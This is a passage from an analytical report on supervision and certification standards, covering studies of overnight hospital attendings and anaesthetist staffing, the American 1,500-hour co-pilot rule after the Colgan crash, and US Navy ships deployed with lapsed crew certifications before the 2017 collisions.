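An attending in the building can help with a decision only if a resident asks or the attending goes to look. In July 2010, the University of California, San Francisco began keeping an attending in its hospital overnight. For *Effects of Increased Overnight Supervision on Resident Education, Decision-Making, and Autonomy* (2012), Haber, Lau and colleagues surveyed residents about nights before and after the change.

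The residents reported calling attendings more often. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), contact before an invasive diagnostic procedure rose from 1.75 to 2.76, and contact before starting drugs to support blood pressure rose from 1.52 to 2.40, though both averages stayed below the middle of the scale. Residents also worried less about waking an attending, but their fear of revealing gaps in their knowledge barely changed. Asked whether this fear stopped them calling, they averaged 2.26 before and 2.25 after, where 5 means strong agreement. Both averages are on the "disagree" side, but residents may be reluctant to admit this fear in a survey.

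The hospital required the night attending to see every new intensive care patient within two hours of admission, whether or not a resident called. Under a rule like this, attendings catch some of the mistakes of residents who do not know they need help.

The survey drew only 43 responses before the change and 53 after, from a little over half of those asked. Residents had to remember the previous year's nights, and the second group included interns who had no earlier nights to compare. The attending also took on some of the admissions, so part of the improvement may have come from a lighter workload. In a similar survey at Maine Medical Center, Trowbridge and colleagues found that 97% of residents and 95% of attendings preferred having an attending in the hospital overnight. About half of each group believed it reduced errors, but the study did not count errors.

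### One anaesthetist and several operations

Hospitals can also reduce supervision by giving each supervisor more to watch. In the United States, an anaesthetist with a medical degree usually directs the anaesthesia for several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) used sign-in and sign-out times from 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017 to work out how many operations each anaesthetist was covering. The study covered 578,815 patients who had major surgery other than heart surgery, and counted those who died within 30 days or had a serious complication, such as a heart problem, bleeding or infection.

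When the anaesthetist covered an average of more than one and up to two operations, 5.06% of patients died or had such a complication. The rate was 5.25% for two to three operations and 5.75% for three to four. The difference between the lightest and heaviest of these workloads is one more patient harmed in about every 145 operations. The odds were 15% higher with the heaviest workload (confidence interval 9 to 21%), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

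Confounding is a more serious worry, because nobody assigned the ratios at random. The researchers matched the groups on characteristics of the patients, operations and hospitals, but the remaining bias could be in either direction. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, Sachin Kheterpal, a professor of anaesthesiology there, said that anaesthetists think covering four rooms should be reserved for situations where it is safe. If hospitals follow that advice, the patients whose anaesthetists covered the most rooms were healthier than the records show, and the true harm is larger. But a hospital may also have its anaesthetists cover more rooms on days when it is short of other staff, and the general shortage would then have caused some of the harm.

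The study concentrated on operations with a nurse anaesthetist and little involvement of trainees, so it is mostly about supervising qualified staff. The harm appeared even though a competent person was in the room throughout. Trainees probably need the anaesthetist more often than nurse anaesthetists do. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, a study at one hospital, found medication errors in 0.10% of operations, but the risk was markedly higher when a supervised intern or resident gave the anaesthetic than when an attending did. None of the errors caused permanent harm. This second study depended largely on staff reporting errors, and a supervised trainee has another person present who may report one, so part of the difference may come from reporting.

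Hospitals also have a financial reason to avoid spreading each anaesthetist across too many theatres. *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed to prevent unnecessary* (2024) concludes that a hospital needs more anaesthesia staff per theatre to avoid idle time than to limit the risk to patients. When two operations that need the same anaesthetist are ready to start at once, one has to wait. The employer pays for that delay itself but pays only part of the cost of a complication.

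Surgeons run operations in parallel for the opposite reason, because it saves time. A senior surgeon does the critical parts of one operation while junior surgeons start or finish another in a different room. Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit (2022), in *Double trouble with double-booking*, report that Massachusetts General paid more than $33 million in settlements over the practice, without admitting liability. Supporters say it gives more patients access to the best surgeons and lets juniors attempt harder operations, according to the review *Ethics in the operating room*. The dispute is hard to settle with outcome studies. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, point out that an analysis of 87,000 operations did not record how experienced the juniors were or what they did while the senior surgeon was away.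 It would count an almost fully trained surgeon closing a wound the same as a beginner doing something harder.

### Null results and preventable deaths

These mostly null results don't rule out that Michael Hurewitz, the liver donor at Mount Sinai, would have lived if a senior doctor had been on the unit. This is partly because serious harm is rare, so even large studies are consistent with a wide range of effects. The ranges below are 95% intervals. The interval for deaths in intensive care comes from Kerlin and colleagues, and the others are rough calculations from the published figures.

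| Comparison | Outcome | Change that the results leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Attending on morning rounds, Boston | Errors | 35% fewer to 10% more |
| Intensivist at night, University of Pennsylvania | Deaths in the unit | 10% fewer to 28% more |
| Attending at night, Hershey | Deaths in hospital | 50% fewer to 34% more |

Suppose that about 1% of Hershey's night admissions die in hospital and that an attending overnight would prevent one in twenty of those deaths. Hershey admits about 2,100 such patients a year, so the attending would save roughly one life a year. Few people would think two doctors' salaries too much to pay for that. But a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need about 600,000 patients in each group, which is about 280 years of Hershey's night admissions per group. The anaesthetist study could detect a difference of less than one percentage point largely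 because it had hundreds of thousands of patients and counted complications as well as deaths. Hershey's figures cannot rule out that the night attending saves a life a year, or that the arrangement causes one extra death a year.

The studies also compared good supervision with slightly better supervision. No trial has left an intern alone with 34 patients, as Mount Sinai did, and no ethics committee would approve one. Where senior help is scarcer, the differences may be larger. *Outcome assessment of emergency laparotomies and associated factors in low resource setting* followed 260 emergency abdominal operations. The odds of a complication were about 60% lower when a consultant took part than when a senior resident operated after consulting one. In the same analysis, the odds were more than three times higher when an anaesthetist helped with care after the operation, probably because doctors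 called anaesthetists to patients who were already doing badly. A similar difference between patients could have distorted the figure for consultants.

Averages may also hide the cases in which supervision matters most. A night attending adds little for most patients, who are stable, but perhaps a great deal for the few who are deteriorating under a resident who has not realised it. In the University of Pennsylvania trial, Kerlin and colleagues found no larger effect on length of stay among the sickest patients, among patients admitted at night, or in the months when residents were newest. This weakens the explanation somewhat, but severity scores at admission do not identify the patients whose resident is about to make a mistake.

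### The case for less supervision

Another, simpler explanation for the null results is that residents who could phone for help were already doing well enough, and the extra supervision mostly added expense. Hershey collected $163,751 in the first year for the services its night attendings billed, which did not cover the two full-time posts, and Maine Medical Center also had to subsidise its night cover. Specialists are also scarce, and Kerlin and colleagues warn that rich hospitals that hire intensivists for the night may draw them away from poorer hospitals, where they might do more good.

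Extra supervisors can also do harm by adding handovers, since someone has to brief the night attending in the evening and the day team in the morning. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* pooled eight studies and found a 44% higher risk of death or complications when one anaesthetist handed over to another during an operation. Results varied widely across the studies. Handovers probably cause only part of the increase, because long, difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift.

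The other objection concerns learning. In the Boston trial, interns spoke for 55 minutes on rounds when an attending joined them and 64 minutes otherwise. With an attending present, the share of interns who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72%, and the share of more senior residents fell from 97% to 58%. Yet the San Francisco residents reported no loss of autonomy when an attending joined the night shift, and 82% of the Maine residents thought they learned more. One likely reason is that the Boston attendings took part in the residents' rounds, while the night attendings were mostly there for admissions and emergencies. Trowbridge and colleagues suggest that their night attendings may also have been too busy with other patients to interfere.

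None of these studies followed residents long enough to see whether closer supervision made them better or worse doctors. Nine fewer minutes of talking is a weak proxy for that, because an intern may learn more by listening to an attending for nine minutes than by speaking. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012) noted in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios* that there was little research on the educational effects of closer supervision.

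The earlier model of the employer's and society's interests left learning out. If supervising one act also costs *g* in lost learning, supervision is worthwhile for society only when

c·p·L > s + g.

In the starting example, supervision prevented $100 of expected loss and cost $40, so it would remain worthwhile unless it also cost more than $60 per act in lost learning. If trainees learn more from correction than from managing alone, *g* is negative and the case for supervision is stronger than in the original model. Nobody has measured *g*, so a hospital that wants to spend less on attendings can defend light supervision as good training, as the internist did before the Bell Commission, and its critics have no figures to disprove this.

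## The 1,500-hour rule for American airline co-pilots

An airline captain and co-pilot (officially the first officer) share the flying, and the one not flying watches the other. A new co-pilot therefore works under direct supervision but is also the only person on board in a position to catch the captain's mistakes. Regional airlines, which fly smaller aircraft on short routes under the big airlines' brands, once hired co-pilots with as few as 250 hours of flying. Since 2013 the usual minimum has been 1,500 hours, a requirement Congress wrote into law after a crash.

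Regional airlines have tried to lower the 1,500-hour minimum for most of the time since it was introduced, including during a severe pilot shortage in 2022. They have not succeeded, although a former regional airline chief executive now runs the Federal Aviation Administration.

### Flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop flying for Continental Airlines was approaching Buffalo in icing conditions. According to the federal investigators' report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (NTSB, 2010), the captain slowed the aircraft for landing and neither pilot noticed how far its speed was falling. It dropped from about 180 knots to 131 in roughly half a minute. The control column then began to shake, which warns that the wings are about to stall and lose lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose, but the captain pulled back. The aircraft stalled and hit a house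 27 seconds after the warning began, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The NTSB concluded that the captain's response to the warning was the probable cause. It listed four contributing factors: the crew did not monitor their speed, they chatted during a stage of flight when the rules forbid it, the captain managed the flight poorly, and Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in ice. It did not list a lack of flight hours.

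| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours when applying to Colgan | 618 | 1,470 |
| Of those, hours flown on instruments in real conditions | 38 | 6 |
| Flight hours at the time of the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
| Hours on this type of aircraft | 111 | 774 |

Critics of the rule have repeated ever since that both pilots had well over 1,500 hours on the night. Its defenders can reply that the hours at hiring matter more. The captain was hired with 618 hours. Under the present rule, he would have needed at least another year or so of flying elsewhere before he could join an airline. It is hard to say whether that would have made him a better pilot.

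The first officer's record is a bigger problem for the rule's defenders. When Colgan hired her, she was only 30 hours short of 1,500, a gap an instructor can close in a few weeks. She had built up her hours as a flight instructor in Arizona, as many applicants do now. Minutes before the crash, the cockpit recorder captured her saying that she had never seen icing conditions before joining Colgan.

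The captain had also failed four FAA flight tests between 1991 and 2007, passing each on another attempt within six weeks. Three of those failures came before Colgan hired him, and he had told the airline about only one. He also failed a routine company check in 2006. Each examiner eventually judged him ready, but no one was required to look at the whole series, and a minimum number of hours does not fix that.

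Low pay affected the first officer's last day. She had earned $15,800 in the previous year and was living with her parents near Seattle. She crossed the country overnight on cargo flights to reach her base at Newark, and rested in the crew room. Before take-off she said she felt ill, but if she called in sick she would have to pay for a hotel. The NTSB examined fatigue but did not list it as a contributing factor.

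### What Congress required

Relatives of the victims lobbied for a new law, and Congress passed one in August 2010. It required every pilot at a scheduled airline to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which previously only captains had needed. To earn the certificate, pilots need at least 1,500 flight hours and must pass a written test and a flight test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also added a compulsory course.

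According to the FAA's final rule (Federal Register, 2013), Congress also wanted pilots to have enough hours in difficult conditions and to be able to work in a crew, in bad weather and at high altitude. The argument has mostly been about total hours, which are much easier to count than experience of that kind.

Congress let the FAA count academic courses toward the 1,500 hours, but only if a course would improve safety more than flying all the hours would. The FAA used this power to create a restricted certificate with lower minimums:

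| Background | Minimum flight hours |
|---|---|
| Military pilot training | 750 |
| Bachelor's degree in aviation with at least 60 credit hours of aviation courses | 1,000 |
| Bachelor's degree in aviation with 30 to 59 such credit hours | 1,250 |
| Associate (two-year) degree in aviation with at least 30 such credit hours | 1,250 |
| Anyone else | 1,500 |

A pilot with the restricted certificate can be a co-pilot but not a captain. Becoming an airline captain requires the full certificate and another 1,000 hours in certain kinds of operation, mostly gained as an airline co-pilot.

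The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported that some safety specialists doubted from the start that the law would do what its supporters hoped. *Airwork*, a column in the American pilots' magazine *Flying*, later argued that hours spent towing advertising banners along a beach do not make anyone competent in an airline cockpit. Instructing is more demanding, but it mostly means short flights in small aircraft near the home airfield, and many instructors with 1,500 hours still lack the long-distance flying that the full certificate requires.

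### Republic's request to hire at 750 hours

The regional airlines first hoped that the FAA would relax its own rule. Fortune (2016) reported that changes were under discussion and that commuter airlines saw even the 750-hour minimum as an obstacle to recruitment. An FAA advisory committee proposed an Enhanced Qualification Program, which would have replaced some of the hours with extra airline-style training for candidates with a degree or military experience, but the FAA did not adopt it.

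In April 2022 Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the FAA for a waiver to let graduates of its own flight school qualify at 750 hours, as military pilots do. Under the plan described in the FAA's *Denial of Exemption* (2022), Republic would select candidates with interviews and aptitude tests and train them to airline procedures. After they qualified, they would teach at the school to gain experience, and they would take about 360 hours of classes with an exam at the end of each course. They would then train in simulators before starting at the airline. Anyone who fell below the standard at any stage would have to go back to the ordinary route.

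Republic was therefore proposing to replace some of the required flight hours with a series of judgments about each pilot. The proposal kept more of the old system than Republic's publicity suggested, since its students finished flight school with a little over 300 hours and would have earned most of the rest as instructors. Unlike under the old system, the airline would have supervised this period, with its own manuals and regular checks.

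Randy Babbitt supported the request. He had once led the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, and became head of the FAA four months after the Colgan crash. Werfelman's *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* reports that he thought a structured course with training for emergencies and crew work was worth more than hundreds of unsupervised hours in a single-engine aircraft. Republic also argued that its course was cheaper, at $75,000 against about $171,000 for training and tuition at a public university.

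The FAA received 98 comments, about 73 of them opposed. ALPA said that airlines should solve their staffing problems with better pay. Flight schools also objected, partly because they would lose instructors to the airlines sooner. Pilots who need hours will teach for low wages, so flight schools gain from the rule much as New York's hospitals gained from residents. A former instructor at Republic's school wrote that its course was too fast and left students no room to make their own decisions and learn from mistakes.

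In September 2022 the FAA refused, for several reasons:

- Military trainees go through a more competitive selection and fly complex, high-performance turbine aircraft. Republic's students would train in light propeller aircraft.
- Republic had compared its graduates with other pilots in general, without allowing for differences in education, experience or total hours.
- The good test results it cited came from students in its existing programme, not from anyone who had gone through the proposed one at half the hours.
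- Several of the safeguards it offered were things the regulations already required.
- A change that other airlines would want to copy should go through public rulemaking, not an exemption for one company.

The FAA also wrote that it "lacks statutory authority to regulate based on a perceived shortage of pilots". An airline therefore could not use a staffing problem, however serious, to argue for a lower hours requirement.

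Republic had some reason to complain, because the FAA wanted evidence about co-pilots hired at 750 hours, and nobody could produce it without permission to hire them. But Republic could have gathered some evidence without a waiver. It could have put its students through the full course, tested them in a simulator at 750 hours against ordinary new hires with 1,500, and had examiners grade both groups without knowing which group each pilot came from. This would not have measured accident rates, but it would have been much better evidence than what Republic submitted.

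The scheme also had a conflict of interest that better data would not have fixed. Republic was short of pilots, and it would have owned the school, set many of the tests and employed the graduates. Outside examiners would still have conducted the official flight tests, but the captain of flight 3407 had eventually passed all of his.

### From the Senate amendment to the 2024 Act

*The pilot shortage isn't so bad that a regional airline can hire* (Koenig, 2022) reported that Bryan Bedford, then Republic's chief executive, was "disappointed but not surprised" by the refusal. The campaign moved to Congress, which had to renew the FAA's legal authority. In 2023 John Thune, a senior Republican senator, proposed an amendment that would have let more training count toward the 1,500 hours. Democratic senators and ALPA opposed it, saying it would "water down" safety, according to *Flying*.

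The resulting FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024 kept the 1,500 hours and ordered the FAA to set up an Enhanced Qualification Program, a name the advisory committee had used, by November 2024. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the program as a standard course to introduce candidates for the restricted certificate to airline procedures, cockpit automation and particular aircraft. In February 2026, FAA officials told the GAO that they had written the requirements internally but could not say when they would publish them. Schools and airlines cannot plan courses until the FAA publishes the requirements.

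### Charter flights

The rule applies only to airlines that operate under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. Charter and small commuter operators come under Part 135, which lets a co-pilot fly with a commercial certificate, which pilots can normally get at about 250 hours. According to GAO, Part 135 operators can run scheduled flights with propeller aircraft of up to nine seats and on-demand flights with aircraft of up to 30 seats.

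The 30-seat limit is less restrictive than it looks because separate rules for public charters let a company hire a whole aircraft and sell the seats individually on a published timetable. Legally, the flight is still on demand. Dallas-based JSX sells tickets this way for 30-seat jets, and in 2022 SkyWest, one of the largest regional airlines, applied to serve small towns with a charter subsidiary. ALPA saw this as an attempt to avoid the 1,500-hour rule. The operators replied that many of their pilots had more experience than the minimum and that small towns needed the flights.

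In June 2024 the FAA announced that it would propose a rule to bring such flights under the airline regulations and would also consider a new category for scheduled flights with 10 to 30 seats. In April 2026 the GAO report still described the 30-seat on-demand category as current. The seat limit keeps this gap fairly small, because regional jets often have 50 to 76 seats and an operator who removes half of them has to charge more for the rest.

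### How the shortage eased

When air travel collapsed in 2020, the big airlines paid many senior pilots to retire early. Demand recovered quickly, and the big airlines hired pilots from regional carriers to fill their vacancies. GAO interviewed or received written answers from 29 airlines, airports, schools and other organisations about what happened next. One big airline told GAO that it had withdrawn regional flights from 29 airports in 2022, at the height of the pilot shortage.

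Regional airlines raised average pay for first-year co-pilots. At 12 of these airlines, it rose from $45 an hour in 2017 to about $52 in 2021 and $93 in 2024, all in 2024 dollars. Airlines pay for flight hours, so at 900 hours a year the 2024 rate would come to about $84,000. The co-pilot of flight 3407 had earned the equivalent of roughly $23,000. Some airlines also offered bonuses, in one case $15,000 for joining and up to $150,000 for staying.

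This change was large for the airlines but small per ticket. The extra $41 an hour for the co-pilot, spread over 60 passengers, comes to about 70 cents each per hour in the air. Bonuses and higher pay for captains would add to that, and the cost per passenger would be higher on a half-empty flight from a small town. Still, it is not obvious that passengers would prefer a less experienced co-pilot to save the money.

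More people trained as pilots between 2017 and 2024. Enrolment at 31 aviation schools that reported figures for both years grew from 11,585 to 19,404, and the number of new airline transport pilot certificates issued each year rose from 4,449 to 9,513. Higher pay probably helped, though the figures start before the large raises and GAO did not try to separate the causes.

Demand fell even more sharply. Nine large airlines hired about 22,600 pilots in 2022 and 2023 combined, then just over 4,000 in 2024, partly because Boeing and Airbus were late delivering aircraft. Regional airlines could keep their pilots, and the number of pilots at those airlines rose from 14,051 in 2023 to 15,216 in 2024. By 2025 the airlines GAO spoke to said a lack of pilots was no longer limiting their schedules, and many of the bonus schemes had ended.

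The rule therefore stayed in force through the shortage, but no one has shown that higher pay alone would have ended the shortage. Some interviewees expected hiring to pick up once the new aircraft arrive. About 3,000 airline pilots a year will also reach the mandatory retirement age of 65 between 2025 and 2029.

The rule also explains only part of the loss of flights. Departures from the smallest airports with scheduled service fell 47% between 2000 and 2018, compared with 7% at large ones, and the decline began long before co-pilots needed 1,500 hours. GAO lists the rule as one of several causes, along with higher operating costs, shrinking towns, larger aircraft and people who prefer to drive. Travel by car is far more dangerous per mile than travel by airliner, so if the rule ends a town's flights and its residents drive to a distant airport, the added risk on the road offsets some of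 any safety gain in the air.

### A shortage of captains

GAO's interviewees said the regional airlines were mainly short of captains. The regional airlines could hire co-pilots with the required hours straight from flight schools, but the big airlines were hiring away their captains faster than co-pilots could qualify to replace them.

Lower entry requirements would have done little about this in 2022. At a hypothetical airline with 1,000 captains who each fly 800 hours a year, the co-pilots also fly 800,000 hours in total, because every flight needs one captain and one co-pilot. If each co-pilot needs 1,000 hours to become a captain, at most 800 can qualify in a year, whether the airline has 1,000 co-pilots or 1,500. With the extra 500, the same flying would be split among more people, and everyone would take longer to qualify. Something like this did happen, since the Regional Airline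 Association told GAO that co-pilots were not building hours at the normal pace.

Over several years the lower minimum could help more. A co-pilot hired at 1,500 hours can become a captain at about 2,500, while one hired at 750 could do so at about 1,750, perhaps a year earlier. A shorter and cheaper route would also attract more people to the job. But the benefit would come partly from having captains with 30% less experience, which people rarely mention in the public debate about co-pilots.

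The association said that airlines lacked new co-pilots as well as captains. Where co-pilots were lacking, a lower minimum would have returned some aircraft to service. ALPA denied any shortage, pointing out that almost 52,000 pilots had obtained airline certificates from the second half of 2013 through 2021, while the industry hired 30,000. Some of those certificate holders fly for the military or foreign airlines, or have left flying, so the figures overstate how many the regional airlines could have recruited.

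### Has the rule made flying safer?

According to Werfelman, ALPA told the FAA in 2022 that only one airline passenger since 2010 had died in an accident to which pilot performance contributed, and that pilot performance had not been the probable cause of any passenger's death. That passenger died in Alaska in 2019, when an aircraft with wrongly wired brakes landed with too strong a tailwind and ran off the runway.

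The impressive record is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. The 1,500-hour minimum took effect in August 2013, three years into the record, though some airlines may have started hiring more experienced pilots before then. That leaves nine years under the rule up to ALPA's count. If pilot error would have caused a fatal passenger crash every four years on average without the rule, there would still be about a one in ten chance of having none in nine years.

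ALPA's figure also covers only passenger flights. In February 2019 a cargo jet flying for Atlas Air under the same rules crashed in Texas, killing three people. The NTSB attributed the crash to the co-pilot, who had mistakenly pushed the nose down. He had more than 5,000 hours. Like the captain of flight 3407, he had well over the required 1,500 hours and had concealed a history of failed tests from his employer.

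(The worst American airline accident since 2009, the collision of a regional jet with an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, killed 67 people. It tells us little about the rule, because the main questions there concerned the helicopter's route and air traffic control.)

The 2010 Act, U.S. Congress' *111th Congress Public Law 216*, also ordered a database of pilots' records, so that airlines could see failures that applicants left out. It required the FAA to make rules on stall recognition and recovery training, extra training for pilots who had failed checks, mentors for new pilots and leadership training for new captains. New limits on pilots' duty hours followed. These measures address what went wrong on flight 3407 more directly than the 1,500-hour requirement does. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022), which reproduces the investigators' conclusions, calls for training in monitoring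 and leadership, and criticises the first officer for not challenging the captain when he departed from procedures. ALPA itself calls the certificate rules the major part of a package that works together. If the parts do work together, the accident record cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

Studies of training give the critics some support. In 2010 university researchers compared the training records of about 2,000 new pilots at regional airlines. Those who did best had typically studied aviation at college, held instructor certificates and arrived with 500 to 1,000 flight hours. Pilots with more hours may have done worse because they included people whom airlines had already turned down, rather than because of the extra hours. The researchers also measured success in training, not safety on airline flights, and universities that sell aviation degrees have an interest in the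 result.

Airlines in Europe routinely hire co-pilots with about 200 hours from structured courses, and their safety record is broadly similar to the American one, which is good evidence that 1,500 hours are not necessary. It does not show that the United States could simply drop the number, because European cadets are closely selected and train for airline work from the start. Before 2013, American regional airlines could hire co-pilots at 250 hours without comparable selection or training. That was how Colgan came to employ a captain who had joined with 618 hours and two failed tests that the airline did not know about.

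The rule probably made some difference by ending the hiring of the least experienced pilots, but there is little reason to think that 1,500 is the right number. The FAA accepts 1,000 hours from graduates of approved degree courses. It could learn more by comparing the later training and safety records of co-pilots who entered at 750, 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 hours. The groups also differ in ways other than hours, but after thirteen years each should have enough pilots to allow for many of those differences.

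### Bedford at the FAA

In March 2025 President Trump nominated Bedford to run the FAA. ALPA told The Air Current that it had "concerns" about his past efforts against the rule. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025) reported that at his confirmation hearing in June, Bedford favoured structured training but would not promise to keep the 1,500 hours. Plane & Pilot's *Bedford Confirmed to Lead FAA Amid Turmoil* reported that the rule was the largest point of dispute and that only one Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, voted to advance the nomination. Bedford took office in July. By then Thune, another of the rule's best-known critics, led the Senate's Republican majority.

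The rule nevertheless stayed. ALPA was still campaigning for it in February 2026, when its president, Jason Ambrosi, said that passengers do not deserve "on-the-job training in an airliner", a view ALPA (2026) presents as the union's settled position. In July, *What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?* (Cowley, 2026) described the 1,500 hours as the current requirement. In October, Bedford was still in charge and was considering a different relaxation. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reported that he thought extra training and changes to the aircraft might justify a new way for one pilot to fly some Citation business jets. That would not affect airline co-pilots, but it fits his long-held view that good training can replace a fixed requirement.

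### Why the number held

The statute probably did the most to protect the rule, because only Congress can abolish the 1,500-hour minimum. The FAA can credit more courses toward the minimum, but it must first find that a course improves safety more than the hours it replaces, and then defend a new rule in public. The airlines have never had the data to support such a finding. If the FAA had set the number on its own authority, it could have looked for a compromise in 2022, when members of Congress were writing to it about lost flights.

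The victims' families gave the rule more political weight than a technical standard normally has. Any senator who proposes to weaken it has to explain the change to the families. The union had the money and expertise to defend the rule in Congress and at the FAA for more than a decade. It also had a financial interest, because a rule that makes pilots scarce helps to raise their pay. That interest is a reason to check the union's figures, but it also meant that the union was always watching for attempts to loosen the rule. No group in New York had as strong a reason to insist that attending physicians stay overnight.

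Timing also helped. The pressure was greatest in 2022, when the FAA's leaders were unsympathetic to Republic. By the time Bedford arrived at the FAA, airlines were no longer short of pilots and had less to gain from fighting the rule.

Airlines obey the 1,500-hour rule because the FAA or its examiner has to certify a co-pilot before an airline can put them in the cockpit. An airline that is short of co-pilots cannot issue the certificate itself. Pilots can still exaggerate their hours, because they keep their own logbooks. The rule is easy to defend because it is a simple number, and everyone understands what halving it would mean, but simplicity does not explain why airlines comply. New York's 80-hour limit for residents was just as simple, and hospitals broke it for years. They wrote the rotas themselves, and inspectors could discover violations only afterwards.

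## US Navy ships that sailed with expired certifications

The US Navy certifies its own crews and also decides when they sail. When it wanted more ships at sea than it had fully certified crews for, it could send ships whose crews weren't fully certified. It did this more and more often in the western Pacific. In 2017, two Japan-based destroyers collided with merchant ships, killing seven sailors on the USS Fitzgerald on 17 June and ten on the USS John S. McCain on 21 August.

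### How a crew earns its certificates

A destroyer's crew needs separate certificates for areas of work such as navigation, seamanship, communications and undersea warfare. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), written in the two months after the second collision, describes how a crew earns them after a long maintenance period. The ship's immediate headquarters first checks that the crew can handle the ship safely enough to go to sea for testing and training. For each area, the Afloat Training Group, the Navy's own trainers and assessors, then checks the equipment, teaches the basics, runs practical training and gives a formal test. For seamanship, the crew has to recover someone who has fallen overboard and moor the ship to a buoy.

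Each certificate therefore depends on a judgment that the ship is ready, and it expires after a set period. Ships based in the United States follow a 36-month cycle and, with few exceptions, complete their certificates before they deploy. Ships based in Japan follow a 24-month cycle and are on call throughout, except during major maintenance.

When a certificate lapsed and the crew could not quickly regain it, the captain wrote a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. It had to describe the risks of operating without the certificate, steps to reduce them (such as extra oversight or specialists borrowed from another ship) and how the crew would get certified. Headquarters could then make an informed decision about whether to use the ship. The plan served as a waiver, which the Navy meant to be rare.

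By 2017 nearly every Japan-based ship had at least one expired certification. Almost all the plans for handling these lapses attributed them to too little time for training and proposed rescheduling it. The U.S. Navy's review concluded that the process had become an "administrative acknowledgement" that certificates had expired. The Seventh Fleet, which runs operations in the western Pacific, needed the ships and also decided whether to use them based on these plans. No independent body oversaw the certification process.

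### Counting the lapses

According to GAO figures that Pendleton (2017) gave the Senate in *Navy Readiness*, 37% of the warfare certificates for Japan-based cruiser and destroyer crews had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in the GAO's May 2015 report. Over two-thirds of the expired certificates were at least five months out of date. Pendleton told a House hearing that seamanship certificates had lapsed on eight of the 11 ships, Defense Daily reported. The Navy's figures show almost the same decline, with completed certifications falling from 93% in 2014 to 62% in 2016, so most of it probably happened before 2017.

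Press reports gave two different counts for the ships that collided. In September 2017 they said that the Fitzgerald had lapsed in all ten areas and the McCain in six of ten. Those figures covered only a group of mission areas called "Tier Two". The GAO later gave a congressman the full list of 22 certificates as of 26 June, which CNN obtained. Subtracting one count from the other gives the rest:

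| Lapsed certificates | Fitzgerald | McCain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten "Tier Two" areas | 10 | 6 |
| The other 12 | 5 | 1 |
| All 22 | 15 | 7 |

The Navy had objected to the September figures because the GAO left out 12 lower-level qualifications, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). A Navy official said that ships in the Pacific had a better record on these basics. The full list supports this for the McCain, where only one of the 12 had lapsed, but much less for the Fitzgerald, where five had. The objection also doesn't explain the Fitzgerald's seamanship certificate, which had been expired for ten months, since seamanship is hardly an advanced warfighting skill.

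### More missions and no time to train

The Navy had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017, but kept about 100 deployed throughout, so the share of the fleet deployed rose from 30% to 36%. Basing ships abroad, closer to where they were needed, was one way to get more use out of each ship. The number based overseas doubled from 20 in 2006 to 40 in 2017.

Pendleton explained that these ships spent more time deployed mainly because the Navy cut their training and maintenance. The planned schedule for a cruiser or destroyer based in the United States set aside 26% of its time for training. The schedule for one based in Japan set aside none, with 67% for deployment and 33% for maintenance. Crews in Japan had to "train on the margins", as Navy personnel put it, which meant training while under way or in the short gaps between trips.

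Demand grew further in 2016, when cruisers and destroyers in the Seventh Fleet spent an average of 162 days at sea, up from 116 in 2015. Repairs also overran, which left crews less time to train. According to the U.S. Navy's review, the fleet's headquarters did not consistently rank its missions by importance, so "every task was a priority", and it generally did not ask for extra ships.

The Navy had also cut crews in the early 2000s to save on personnel, under a policy called "optimal manning". The GAO found no analysis to support the cuts. With fewer sailors to maintain them, the ships deteriorated, and the extra running costs exceeded the savings. The Navy later reversed some of the cuts, but a Navy study in 2014 still found sailors on duty 108 hours a week, against an allowance of 81.

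Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee and whose father and grandfather gave the destroyer its name, blamed budget cuts. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, cited both money and the pace of operations. The Navy's review, however, found that direct funding for the Japan-based ships had not contributed, apart from crewing, although shortages elsewhere meant that ships from the United States could do little to help.

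The Navy's shortcuts had seemed to work, which explains its case better than the model at the start of this report, in which an employer cuts supervision because other people bear most of the loss. The Navy lost its own sailors and the use of its own ships, and Senator McCain put the repairs at more than half a billion dollars. Rasmussen expected safety margins to erode through shortcuts that seem to work. According to the review, ships had been completing their missions, and this success reinforced headquarters' trust in its earlier decisions. Richardson said that rising demand "led those in command to rationalize declining standards" (ExecutiveGov, 2018).

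The GAO had pointed to the problem two years before the collisions, in May 2015, when only 7% of the certificates had expired. It reported that Japan-based ships had no dedicated training periods, and recommended a sustainable schedule for all ships based overseas. The Defense Department agreed, and said later that year that it had drawn up new schedules, but those for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review in August 2017. The department had also agreed to assess the long-term risks of basing ships overseas, but had sent more ships without doing so.

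### What caused the collisions

The Fitzgerald was crossing a crowded shipping lane at night. The officers on the bridge confused two nearby ships and did not properly work out how close they would pass. A second team, which tracks other vessels by radar from the combat information center below, was inattentive and did not know the container ship ACX Crystal was near. The officer in charge of the watch ordered a hard turn, but the officer relaying the orders froze, and the ship began to turn only about 30 seconds before impact.

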